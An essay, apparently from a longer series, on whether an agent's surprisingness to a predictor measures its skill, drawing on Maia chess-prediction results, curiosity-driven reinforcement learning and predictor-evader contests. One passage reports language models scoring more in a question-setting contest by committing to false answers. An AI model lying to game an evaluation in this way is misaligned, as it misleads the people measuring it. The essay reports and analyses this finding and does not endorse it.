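Most chess programs look for the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the Maia programs, which look for the move a person is most likely to play. They use the same type of neural network as AlphaZero, but learn from human games instead of games against themselves. Given a position and the 12 turns before it (six per player), the network computes a probability for each legal move. It doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions of human moves less accurate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

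The researchers trained nine Maia models, each on 12 million Lichess games between players rated in the same 100-point band, from 1100 to 1199 for Maia 1100 up to 1900 to 1999 for Maia 1900. For the test, they drew 10,000 other games from each band. They dropped the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played.

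Each model was most accurate on players rated near those it was trained on. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8 percent, on players rated in the 1200s, and Maia 1900 at 52.9 percent, on players rated in the 1900s. The lowest accuracy, 46 percent, came from Maia 1900 predicting players rated in the 1100s, who are much weaker than its training players. A mismatch in skill makes prediction harder whether the players are stronger or weaker than those the model was trained on.

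### Surprisal in three rating groups

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports perplexity, which gives the expected surprisal, as well as accuracy, which measures only how often predictions are right. Its single model replaces the nine earlier ones, takes the position and both players' ratings as input, and was trained on 169 million games. Tang and colleagues compared it with three of the original models on players rated below 1600, from 1600 to 1999, and 2000 or above. They call the top group "Master", though about a tenth of Lichess players have ratings above 2000.

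The table gives the expected surprisal in bits, with the perplexity in brackets.

| Predictor | Below 1600 | 1600–1999 | 2000 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 2.34 (5.05) | 2.48 (5.56) | 2.59 (6.01) |
| Maia 1500 | 2.32 (4.98) | 2.41 (5.31) | 2.46 (5.50) |
| Maia 1900 | 2.15 (4.44) | 2.24 (4.71) | 2.28 (4.86) |
| Maia-2 | 2.10 (4.30) | 1.96 (3.90) | 2.01 (4.02) |

(The paper's introduction gives average perplexities of 4.67 and 4.07 "bits", but the unit is a slip. The corresponding surprisals are about 2.2 and 2.0 bits.)

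Under Maia 1100, surprisal rises with skill, as you would expect if stronger players are harder for a weak model to predict. Yampolskiy's heuristic that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence fits less well. The lowest group is closest to Maia 1100's own level and already scores 2.34 bits, about nine tenths of the top group's score, so most of the surprisal is present even where the skill gap is smallest.

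The weakest players' moves have the highest surprisal under Maia-2. The top group's surprisal is only 0.04 bits higher than the middle group's, and the table gives no margins of error. The model's design may also contribute to this difference, because it puts everyone rated above 2000 into one category and so makes the same prediction for a good amateur as for a grandmaster.

Both rows describe the same players making the same moves, so their entropy is the same, and any difference between the rows comes from the forecast gap. For the top group, switching from Maia 1100 to Maia-2 lowers surprisal by 0.58 bits, more than twice the 0.25 bits that separate the top and bottom groups under Maia 1100. Surprisal here depends more on which model made the forecast than on the player's rating.

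One puzzle from the paper has a checkmate in one move. Maia-2 gives that move a probability of 0.22 if the player is rated 1100 and 0.45 if the player is rated 1900. The surprisal of the checkmate therefore falls from 2.18 bits to 1.15 bits as the rating rises, though the move is equally good in both cases.

The row for Maia 1900 is odd because this model learned from fairly strong players, yet its surprisal is lowest for the weakest group. Its accuracy shows the opposite pattern in the next table, which gives the percentage of moves matched on a different set of positions. The table also includes two strong chess engines, Leela and Stockfish, which try to play well rather than predict human moves.

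| Predictor | Below 1600 | 1600–1999 | 2000 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| Leela (strongest version tested) | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Stockfish (searching 15 half-moves deep) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |

Accuracy and surprisal may conflict because they were measured on different positions. But they could also disagree on the same positions, because a model can predict one group's moves correctly more often and still give far too little probability to the moves it misses. Either way, the rising surprisal under the older Maia models is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. As the players get better, accuracy falls only for the predictor trained on weak players and rises steadily for both engines.

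A second set of games supports the pattern found with Maia-2. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tested predictors on 110 individual players of blitz chess, a faster form of the game, using 2,048 positions from each. They matched the predictor to each player's approximate strength, either by choosing the Maia model with the nearest rating or by giving Maia-2 the player's rating. With this matching, expected surprisal in the sample fell as skill rose, from 2.55 to 2.45 to 2.36 bits with the nearest Maia model, and from 2.26 to 2.15 to 2.07 bits with Maia-2.

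The researchers then adapted the predictor to each player. Using about 20 of a player's past games lowered average surprisal from 2.18 bits to 2.10, and using about 2,500 lowered it to 2.07. The test moves were the same as before, so the drop came from the predictor learning the player's habits. Much of the remaining surprisal may be impossible for any predictor to remove because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* points out, a player won't always make the same decision when a position recurs.

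### Agreement with engines

Skill varies widely among people on Lichess, and engines extend the range at both ends. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took versions of Leela from different stages of its training. Leela starts by moving at random and improves by playing itself, so its early versions are very weak and its late ones extremely strong. The researchers labeled the versions by Leela's internal ratings, which aren't comparable with Lichess ratings. For each pair of programs, they counted how often both picked the same move in positions from human games.

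| Version of Leela | Share of positions in which Maia 1100 picks the same move |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 32% |
| 1600 | 39% |
| 2200 | 48% |
| 2700 | 54% |
| 3200 | 57% |

These figures rise from top to bottom, but they should fall if skill alone made an agent hard to predict. The version that disagrees most with Maia 1100 is the closest to random play, though still some way from fully random. A player who chose evenly among 30 legal moves would match any forecast only about 3 percent of the time.

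Stockfish shows no such trend. Maia 1100 picks the same move as Stockfish 43 percent of the time when Stockfish searches one half-move ahead, 38 percent at five, 41 percent at nine and 42 percent at fifteen. Searching deeper makes Stockfish much stronger but hardly changes how often its moves match a club player's.

Maia 1100 predicts the moves of one very capable engine 15 percentage points more accurately than those of the other, even with both at their strongest settings. The two engines choose the same move in only 47 percent of positions, and the strongest Leela agrees with Maia 1100, a model of 1100-rated players, more often than with Stockfish. One plausible reason is that Maia and Leela share a network design, whereas this version of Stockfish relies on rules written by human experts and on fast search. An agent's method of choosing moves can affect agreement as much as the quality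 of those moves.

Stronger and weaker human players also choose many of the same moves. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900, which imitate players 800 rating points apart, give the highest probability to the same move in 65 percent of positions. When Tang and colleagues changed only the player's rating in Maia-2's input, the model's top move changed in at most 22 percent of positions. Changing only the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6 percent. Skill affects only a minority of decisions, which helps explain why the average surprisal of the three rating groups differs so little.

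### Good moves and easy positions

Both Maia papers report that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Stockfish to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move available. The models predicted moves more often when the reduction was smaller. Tang and colleagues found the same with Maia-2 and suggest that this is because people try to avoid mistakes, so the mistakes they do make are more random.

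An unexpected human move is therefore worse, on average, than an expected one. Some invented figures show how much this is worth as a clue. If 80 percent of a player's moves are good, and the predictor anticipates 60 percent of the good moves and 30 percent of the bad ones, then it misses 32 good moves and 14 bad ones in every hundred. A missed move is bad 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for moves in general. Seeing an unexpected move should lower your opinion of it somewhat, but most unexpected moves are still good. (The Go study by Shin and colleagues, in which novel moves were slightly worse than others for most of the period, points in the same direction.)

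This also suggests why surprisal can either rise or fall with skill. Strong players are easier to predict because they make fewer mistakes, but they also find good moves that weaker players would overlook, which a model of weaker players has more trouble predicting. For Maia 1100, the second effect seems to be larger. A predictor that expects good moves from strong players benefits more from their making fewer mistakes.

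Positions with one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, are easy to predict whoever is playing. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model they tested became more accurate as the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves grew. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, found that human moves also became more predictable as a game went on, with a sharp jump near the end.

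Each rating group was tested on positions from its own games, so the groups' average surprisal can differ because their positions differ. Suppose an obvious recapture carries 0.2 bits of surprisal and any other decision 2.5 bits, whoever is playing. If recaptures make up 40 percent of one group's positions and 20 percent of another's, the two groups average 1.58 and 2.04 bits. The difference of 0.46 bits comes entirely from the mix of positions, and it is larger than any difference between rating groups in the perplexity table. Real groups probably differ less than this in their share of easy decisions, but the published averages don't correct for any such difference.

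The agreement between Maia 1100 and the versions of Leela avoids this problem because every program chose moves in the same positions. Comparisons between two predictors on the same rating group also avoid it.

### Better predictors and the strongest humans

Predictors have improved quickly since the first Maia models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current successor, Maia-3, which takes as input both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. On a set of 884,049 positions from blitz games that Zhang and colleagues had compiled, Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of moves, compared with 51.6 percent for the nearest-rated original Maia model, 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 55.7 percent for Allie, Zhang and colleagues' own model. The share of missed moves fell from 48.4 percent with the original Maia to 42.9 percent with Maia-3. Because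 the games had already been played, the whole drop came from better prediction.

Maia-3 is given every player's rating, but its accuracy still depends on rating. It appears to level off at around 50 percent for players of low and intermediate skill, is higher for strong players, and drops for those rated above 2600. So even with a single predictor that takes rating into account, predictability doesn't consistently rise or fall as skill increases.

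Monroe and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty, which correspond roughly to entropy and forecast gap. In their account, weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, so it has high entropy and a better model would improve predictions little. Strong play is more consistent but follows from deeper reasoning, so more of its surprisal comes from the model's shortcomings. As evidence, they report that making the model larger improves predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Showing the model the previous positions helps most with weak players, perhaps because those positions reveal something about the person.

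Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. When they let Allie search ahead before predicting, its accuracy improved for players rated about 2300 and above. This is good evidence for the idea behind Vinge's principle, since an expert is hard to predict partly because she has looked further ahead than the predictor.

Nobody yet knows whether the drop in accuracy above 2600 is due to the players or the model. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the best achievable accuracy keeps rising with rating or falls at the top. Data at the highest ratings are scarce. The original test set had only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, which gave a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points. Adding recent games brought the margin below 1 point at every rating except 2900.

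A much simpler predictor also does poorly at both extremes of skill. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, trained seven language models on games from seven rating groups. The models treat moves as words and predict each one from the previous four. Accuracy was especially low in the middle of the game for the weakest group (ratings up to 1000) and the strongest (2250 and above). Zhong and colleagues suspect that the novices were hard to predict because their moves were nearly random, and the experts because their strategies were sophisticated. The models don't encode the rules of chess and can even predict illegal moves, so the result is little evidence of how accurately a good predictor would predict either group's moves.

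Their other experiment used surprisal to guess which rating group a game came from. They computed the game's total surprisal under seven models, one for each rating group, and chose the group whose model gave the lowest total. After 16 half-moves, this was right 31.7 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. The information about skill came from comparing the models. A high total under only one model would have been ambiguous, because the players could have been either stronger or weaker than that model's group.

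### Players stronger than any human

The rating groups consist of people, but the view that superior agents are surprising is often about agents far more capable than people. The most relevant evidence on such agents in the Maia papers is the agreement figures for Leela, but agreement on the top move can't be converted into surprisal.

The earlier four-move forecast of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 shows why. Imagine a strong agent that plays the top move 57 percent of the time and the fourth move otherwise. Its expected surprisal is

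0.57 × 0.51 + 0.43 × 5.64 = 2.72 bits

A weak agent plays the top move only 32 percent of the time, but otherwise chooses the second move, for

0.32 × 0.51 + 0.68 × 2.32 = 1.74 bits

These agents match the forecast exactly as often as the strongest and weakest versions of Leela match Maia 1100, but the stronger agent's surprisal is one bit higher. A superhuman player might well behave a little like this, playing ordinary moves most of the time and occasionally one that hardly any human would consider, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

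The positions that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used also came from human games. A strong engine playing its own game can steer towards positions that people rarely reach, and a predictor trained on human games would have few similar positions in its training data. The predictor's surprisal at the engine's moves could be higher in those positions than in the ones from human games.

A direct test would run a predictor such as Maia-3 over engine games and record the probability it gave to every move, including those it failed to predict. The engines should range from nearly random to superhuman, and each should also choose a move in the same fixed set of positions. The fixed set would separate the effect of an engine's choices from the effect of the positions its play leads to. Maia-3's rating input would complicate the test because it accepts values from 0 to 5000, but the model was trained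 on human games, so a rating of 3600 would require extrapolation beyond its training data.

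## Whether an agent's randomness can be told from a predictor's ignorance

Monroe and colleagues' account of chess, in which weak players are inconsistent and strong ones are hard to model, depends on separating the players' entropy from the predictor's forecast gap. Anyone who could do that reliably might still be able to use surprisal as a sign of capability, by subtracting the entropy from the expected surprisal. Agents that choose at random would then lose most of their score. The penalty kicker who mixes perfectly sends 38.5 percent of his shots to his weaker side. Under a forecast of even odds, his expected surprisal is 1 bit, of which 0.96 bits are entropy, so his score would fall to 0.04 bits. The score of the agent that plays all four chess moves with equal probability would fall from 3.03 bits to 1.03.

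Expected surprisal is easy to estimate, since it is an average over recorded choices. Entropy is the hard part.

### Replaying the same position

The most direct method is to put the agent in the same position many times and count its choices. If it plays one move 70 times in 100 and another 30 times, those frequencies estimate its true probabilities, and their entropy is 0.88 bits. Yang and Zhang collected data of this kind by making repeated requests to language models.

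Small samples make the entropy estimate too low. If you observe an agent only once, you see a single move, so its estimated entropy is zero whatever its true entropy is. The table gives the average estimate for an agent that chooses among four moves with equal probability, which has a true entropy of 2 bits.

| Times the agent faces the position | Average estimated entropy, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
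| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.98 |

The estimate falls short because the observed frequencies fit chance variation in the sample in addition to the agent's habits. For large samples, the average shortfall is about (k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where k is the number of moves the agent uses and n is the number of repetitions. An analyst can add this amount back only if n is much larger than k, and she may not know k if some of the agent's rarer moves haven't appeared yet.

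If the entropy estimate is too low, the forecast gap is too high by the same amount, and a random agent looks like a consistent one that the predictor doesn't understand. Most chess positions after the opening occur only once in a player's life, so this method would attribute all the surprisal in them to the predictor. Pooling similar positions has the opposite effect. A player who always castles in one position and always pushes a pawn in another has zero entropy in each, but she seems to choose at random if the analyst treats the two positions as the same.

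The method suits software because an analyst can restore a program to exactly the same state each time. If she also restores its random-number generator, the program will repeat the same move, so she has to decide whether the generator is part of the state. It is harder to use the method with people, who remember seeing the position before and get bored with repetition.

### Reading the probabilities directly

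Some programs compute a probability for each action before choosing one. An analyst with access to those probabilities can calculate the entropy from a single visit to the position, without sampling error.

The analyst needs the probabilities the agent actually acts on, which for a language model depend on the sampling temperature. These are harder to obtain when the model reasons in writing. Suppose a model writes an argument for heads half of the time and for tails the other half, and its answer always follows the argument. Once the argument is written, one option has a probability of 100 percent, so the entropy of the answer is zero, although the choice as a whole has an entropy of 1 bit. To measure that entropy, the analyst would have to sample many arguments and average the answer probabilities that follow them, and the estimate would be unreliable if the sample were small.

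### Training better predictors

Nobody can reset a person or read off her probabilities, but anyone can try to predict her better. Since no predictor's expected surprisal can be lower than the entropy, two predictors scored on the same choices give two bounds:

entropy ≤ expected surprisal under the better predictor

forecast gap of the worse predictor ≥ its expected surprisal − the better predictor's

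For the Lichess players rated 2000 and above, at least 0.58 of Maia 1100's 2.59 bits were therefore ignorance. The players' true entropy could be anywhere from 0 to the 2.01 bits that they scored under Maia-2. (The choices have to be new to both predictors, because a predictor that had memorised the games would score close to zero.)

Surprisal may still be above the entropy when it stops falling. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model can go on learning internally while its error stays flat or even rises. The predictor may also lack a piece of information. If a player attacks whenever her opponent is short of time, someone who can see the clock can predict her perfectly, but her choices will seem partly random to a predictor that sees only the board, however many of her games it is trained on.

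### The noisy TV problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards, ran into the same difficulty when they built agents that look for surprises. Many tasks reward an agent only rarely, for instance when it reaches the exit of a maze. Designers keep it exploring until then by adding a reward for observations it failed to predict. Here the agent is the predictor, and it is predicting its surroundings.

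Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when the agent can watch television static, because the static's surprisal never falls and the agent collects the reward for as long as it watches. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this "noisy TV" problem emerged in 1991, the same year as the original proposal for such a reward.

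In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) defined an agent's reward as the surprisal of its next observation under its own model. They trained agents on 48 Atari video games with no other reward, and one version scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the games. They suggest that game designers tend to lead players from one novelty to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty makes progress. But they warn that if events are random, even an agent with a perfect model earns an average reward equal to their entropy, and it will seek out the events with the most entropy.

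The games didn't show this effect, so Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze that would. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found the goal. With surprisal as an additional reward, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs. Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the surroundings can trap an agent in the same way, even when nothing is random.

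Someone who rates opponents by surprisal makes the same mistake as these curious agents, and gives a high rating to an opponent who acts at random. The remedies for curious agents might therefore also work for rating opponents.

The earliest remedy, now called learning progress, was to reward the agent for prediction errors only if they shrink over time. Another method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. If the next picture is random, the models all settle on the same average prediction, so their predictions stop differing even though they are still wrong every time. A third method estimates how much of the error is noise and subtracts it.

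*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduces a new version of learning progress. A second network predicts how large the main model's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is this predicted error minus the current error. When the agent watches static, the two are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. The method uses an expected earlier error because subtracting the current error from a single earlier error can give a negative result even when the model has learned something.

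They compared the remedies on a task in which an agent drives a car through a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and produced random readings. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible states that each agent visited.

| What earns the reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, for features the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |
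| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |

Learning progress did best in the noisy version, but its lead over disagreement is small for an experiment with five runs and a spread of about 15 points. Without noise, disagreement did clearly better. A remedy can also work against one kind of TV and fail against another. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes one that would lead the agent to ignore a screen flipping between a few preset images but could leave it stuck forever in front of a screen that steps through an endless series of new ones.

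If you rated opponents by learning progress, meaning how much better you get at predicting them, someone rolling dice would soon stop earning credit, but so would anyone whose play is too deep for you to learn. Zhang and colleagues' chess model predicted experts better when it searched ahead. A model without search might never make that improvement, however many of their games it trained on, and it would then treat part of the experts' skill as randomness.

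### Splitting a forecast into two kinds of uncertainty

Disagreement also provides a number for each kind of uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove epistemic, and uncertainty that would remain aleatoric. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives the standard way to compute them from several models' forecasts:

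total uncertainty = entropy of the average forecast

aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual forecasts

epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

If one model is certain that an agent will choose the first of two moves and another is certain that it will choose the second, their average forecast is even odds, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own forecast has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. If both models give even odds, the whole bit is aleatoric.

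These quantities look like the forecast gap and the entropy, but they are computed from the models' forecasts alone and can be wrong about the agent. Suppose five models have learned from the same club games, and all give four moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Since the models agree, the formula attributes 1.23 bits to the agent's randomness and nothing to ignorance. If the agent always plays the fourth move, its entropy is zero and the forecast gap is 5.64 bits. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that both parts can be computed from a model without observing any outcomes, but the term that would connect the model's estimates to the truth is generally "an oracle quantity", which nobody can compute from the model alone.

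Recent experiments mostly give reasons for caution. *Structural Limits* cites several studies in which the two parts rose and fell together, and others in which the epistemic part shrank as models grew, even though their training data were still inadequate. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that estimates of the epistemic part become nearly useless when there is substantial real randomness, which is when an analyst would need them to recognise a random agent.

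*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) got a better result with a different design, which measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance among models and learns aleatoric uncertainty separately. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's mistakes, while the aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity in the data and was almost the same for right and wrong predictions. So the two can be separated, at least in some systems.

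*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, concludes that theory can't validate a split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and that researchers have to check it against outside evidence. It compares the aleatoric part with how much human annotators disagree about a face. For an agent, replayed positions could provide that evidence. An analyst could test a splitting method on programs whose entropy she can measure before trusting it on people.

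### Contests between predictors and evaders

A different approach is to choose opponents that can't be random. Bill Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) describes a contest that amounts to matching pennies for computer programs, in which a predictor tries to match an evader's choices. In each round, both choose 0 or 1, knowing all the earlier choices. The predictor has learned to predict the evader if, from some round onwards, it is right every time.

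Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on how long evaders may compute, some predictor learns to predict all of them. In round n, this predictor lists every program up to n symbols long and runs each one within the time limit. It discards the programs that don't reproduce the evader's past digits, then predicts the next digit output by the first remaining program. The evader's own program is eventually listed and never discarded. Each program ahead of it can cause at most one more mistake before being discarded, and there are only finitely many such programs, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

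The proof also works in reverse, since flipping every digit this predictor produces gives an evader that escapes every predictor within the same time limit. Hibbard therefore calls the game an arms race in computing resources. He also ran experiments with simple programs that learned from tables of past play, in which the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the resources, but when he made random choices more frequent, neither side could keep them all.

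In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard turned the contest into a measure of intelligence. He arranged evaders in levels, with longer computing times at higher levels, and scored a predictor by the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), Alexander and Hibbard also score predictors by how fast the computing times of the evaders they defeat can grow, but propose other scales for that growth.

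Hibbard's evaders are deterministic programs. The predictor's past digits fix an evader's next digit, so its entropy is zero and any surprise comes from the predictor's ignorance. If an evader tossed a fair coin instead, every predictor, however capable, would fail at the level that included it, because no predictor can be right about a coin in every round from some point on. A predictor that tossed a coin would win half of its rounds against any evader without learning to predict one. Hibbard suggests that the measure could accept a success rate below 100 percent as long as it is above 50, and this predictor would still fail.

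So the measure excludes random agents, which works for a designed test but not for an opponent who may be choosing at random. It is also impractical, because Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can compute the original score, or even decide in general which of two predictors has the higher one. For any program M, one can build a predictor that always guesses 1 until M stops running and then copies a better predictor. It outranks a predictor that always guesses 1 only if M stops, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Alexander and Hibbard also grant that an agent could be very intelligent at other things and poor at predicting sequences, or the reverse.

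*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a post based on a 2026 paper by Han and colleagues, describes a contest in which language models set one another yes-or-no questions. Models may ask about secrets, but the scoring is meant to keep them from gaining by it. A model earns points for how widely its rivals' stated probabilities differ. Well-calibrated rivals would all give even odds on a secret coin toss, so that question earns nothing. If a model instead earned points whenever its rivals failed, it could score by asking about a number it was thinking of.

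This is the disagreement remedy again, which has a loophole. The model has to commit to an answer before the others reply, and questions with a false committed answer earned 2.4 times as much as honest ones, perhaps because some rivals expected the lie and others didn't. In another exchange, a model had to say whether the 1,000th decimal digit of π is odd. The digit is fixed, but the model had no reliable access to it, so it gave about even odds, as it would for a coin.

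### An agent with a secret key

A program can be written to exploit this kind of ignorance. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic procedure that expands a short key into a long sequence of digits. Cryptographers design some generators so that, as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation can distinguish their output from coin tosses without the key.

Suppose an agent uses such a generator, with a 400-bit key, to choose evenly among four moves. The expected surprisal of its moves is zero for someone who has the key and 2 bits per move for anyone else with realistic computing power. An outsider lacks only the 400 bits of the key, or 0.04 bits per move over 10,000 moves. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every key against the agent's past moves, and after a few hundred moves probably only the right one would fit. This is why Hibbard concludes that an opponent with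 enough extra computing power will defeat a pseudorandom player. But he also cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history, which is fewer than the 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) possible values of a 400-bit key.

Most of the methods above will therefore classify this agent as random. Replaying a position many times gives an entropy of about 2 bits, unless the analyst can reset the generator. More data won't help a predictor, several models will all assign the options equal probability, and none of them will show any learning progress. Only someone who can read the program and its key will find that the entropy is zero.

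This mistake is fairly harmless for judging capability. Against opponents who can't find the key, the agent plays exactly as well as one with real dice, so it seems reasonable to subtract its 2 bits as well. But an agent whose moves follow from calculations beyond the predictor's reach can also produce surprisal that doesn't fall with more data. An analyst who subtracts everything her predictors fail to learn may therefore subtract surprisal that comes from the agent's skill.

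### What survives the subtraction

Even knowing an agent's entropy exactly would not show whether the agent is capable. Suppose two agents always play the fourth move, which wins in one agent's position and gives away the queen in the other's. Neither has any entropy to subtract, so the forecast gap is 5.64 bits for both under the usual four-move forecast. If the positions keep recurring, a predictor will learn both habits equally fast, so learning progress can't distinguish the agents either.

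Subtraction can produce a ranking that is worse than no ranking at all. Suppose the first move is the best one in the blunderer's position. The forecast gap is 0.51 bits for a player who always chooses that move, 1.03 for one who chooses uniformly at random, and 5.64 for the agent that always gives its queen away. Correcting that order requires an estimate of each move's value.

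## How to condition surprisal on the quality of choices

Once each move has a value, an analyst can give credit for surprising moves that win and subtract it for surprising moves that lose. Some obvious ways of combining surprisal with value still rank a player who moves at random above one who never makes a mistake. Invented agents are useful for comparing these methods because their inventor knows exactly how good they are.

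### Five agents and one forecast

The predictor again gives the four moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and does so in every position. A move's value is the probability of winning after it. In nine positions out of ten, the moves are worth 0.50, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. In the tenth, the last move is worth 0.70 instead of 0.10.

| Agent | How it plays | Expected surprisal, in bits | Mean value |
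|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The first move, or the fourth when it wins | 1.03 | 0.520 |
| Predictable | Always the first move | 0.51 | 0.500 |
| Even mixer | First or second move, evenly | 1.42 | 0.500 |
| Noisy | The first move, but at random on 20% of turns | 1.02 | 0.463 |
| Uniform | All four moves, evenly | 3.03 | 0.315 |

Raw surprisal is highest for the uniform agent, although its choices are worth the least, and is nearly the same for the strong and noisy agents. Subtracting each agent's entropy separates those two. The strong agent never chooses at random, so its score stays at 1.03 bits, while the noisy agent's falls to 0.17. But the uniform agent also scores 1.03 bits after the subtraction, so the best and worst of the five agents are tied.

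### Counting only the good surprises

The simplest fix is to count the surprisal of a choice as zero when its value falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, the even mixer scores 1.42 bits per move, the strong agent 1.03, the uniform agent 0.85, the noisy agent 0.58 and the predictable agent 0.51. The uniform agent plays a bad move nearly half the time but still scores higher than an agent that never plays one. Averaging over only the moves that meet the threshold raises the uniform agent's score to 1.62 bits, which is again the highest.

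A threshold of 0.60 excludes every move except the winning fourth move. The strong agent then scores highest, with 0.56 bits, but the uniform agent comes second, with 0.14, because it sometimes picks the winning move by chance and its blunders don't lower its score.

### Multiplying surprisal by value gain

To make blunders cost something, the analyst can multiply the surprisal of each choice by its value gain, which is the value of the choice minus the value of a baseline choice:

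score = average of [surprisal × (value of the choice − value of the baseline)]

This resembles Simonton's product of improbability and usefulness, except that the second factor here can be negative. The formula is an illustration made up for these agents, not an established measure.

One possible baseline is the average value of the four moves, weighted by the forecast. This average is 0.46 in the ordinary positions and 0.472 in the tenth. Another is the value of the forecast's top move, which is always 0.50 here. The last column leaves out surprisal and gives only the value gain over the top move.

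| Agent | Surprisal × gain over the forecast's average | Surprisal × gain over the top move | Plain gain over the top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +0.147 | +0.113 | +0.020 |
| Even mixer | +0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable | +0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | −0.129 | −0.169 | −0.037 |
| Uniform | −0.727 | −0.844 | −0.185 |

The strong agent scores highest and the uniform agent lowest under both baselines. But under the average baseline, the even mixer scores almost three times as high as the predictable agent, although the two get the same results. This is because the first and second moves are both slightly better than average and the second has higher surprisal, so an agent raises its score by switching between them. When the top move is the baseline, both moves have a gain of zero, so their surprisal doesn't affect the score.

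### A published version from football

*un-xPass* (Robberechts, Van Roy and Davis, 2023) uses the plain gain over the top move to rate football players, with the aim of measuring creativity in passing. It uses one model to forecast where a player will pass the ball, a second to estimate whether a pass to each spot would succeed, and a third to estimate the value of success or failure, defined as the probability of scoring within the next ten actions minus the probability of conceding. A player's rating for a pass is the expected value of that pass minus the expected value of the most likely one.

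In an invented example, a through ball has a 40 percent chance of arriving. It is worth 0.08 if it does and −0.01 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.026. Most players would choose a safe pass with an expected value of 0.014. A player who tries the through ball earns the difference, 0.012, whether or not it arrives. Robberechts and colleagues rate execution separately, as the actual outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of success. They found no strong relationship between the two ratings.

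The paper defines a pass's originality as one minus its forecast probability, but doesn't multiply the rating by it. An unusual pass therefore gets credit for being unusual only if it is also better than the usual one. Kevin De Bruyne had the highest rating per 90 minutes in the 2021/22 Premier League season, at 0.083. This is reassuring, though the paper had already described him as widely regarded as a master of creativity, and a method that ranked an obscure player first might not have seemed convincing.

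Robberechts and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unstable when two passes are about equally likely. Suppose the forecast gives two passes probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, and their values are 0.50 and 0.10. A slight change in the forecast can reverse which pass is more likely, which shifts the gain of every choice in that position by 0.40. An average over the alternatives would change much less. *A context-aware framework to evaluate passing decisions in soccer* (Bajons and Harringer, 2026) compares each pass with a set of realistic alternatives, which is closer to the average baseline.

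### What the surprisal weight adds

The plain gain orders the five agents exactly as the weighted score does, so the weight needs some other justification.

The plain gain has a property that the weighted score lacks, which is that it adds up to a difference in results. Imagine a copycat who always plays the forecast's top move and could take over from the agent at any point. Let V(s) be the copycat's expected result from position s, and use it to value the moves. If the agent's move and the opponent's reply lead from s to s′, the gain is V(s′) − V(s) on average. When you add these gains over a whole game, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends survive:

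expected sum of gains = agent's expected result − copycat's expected result

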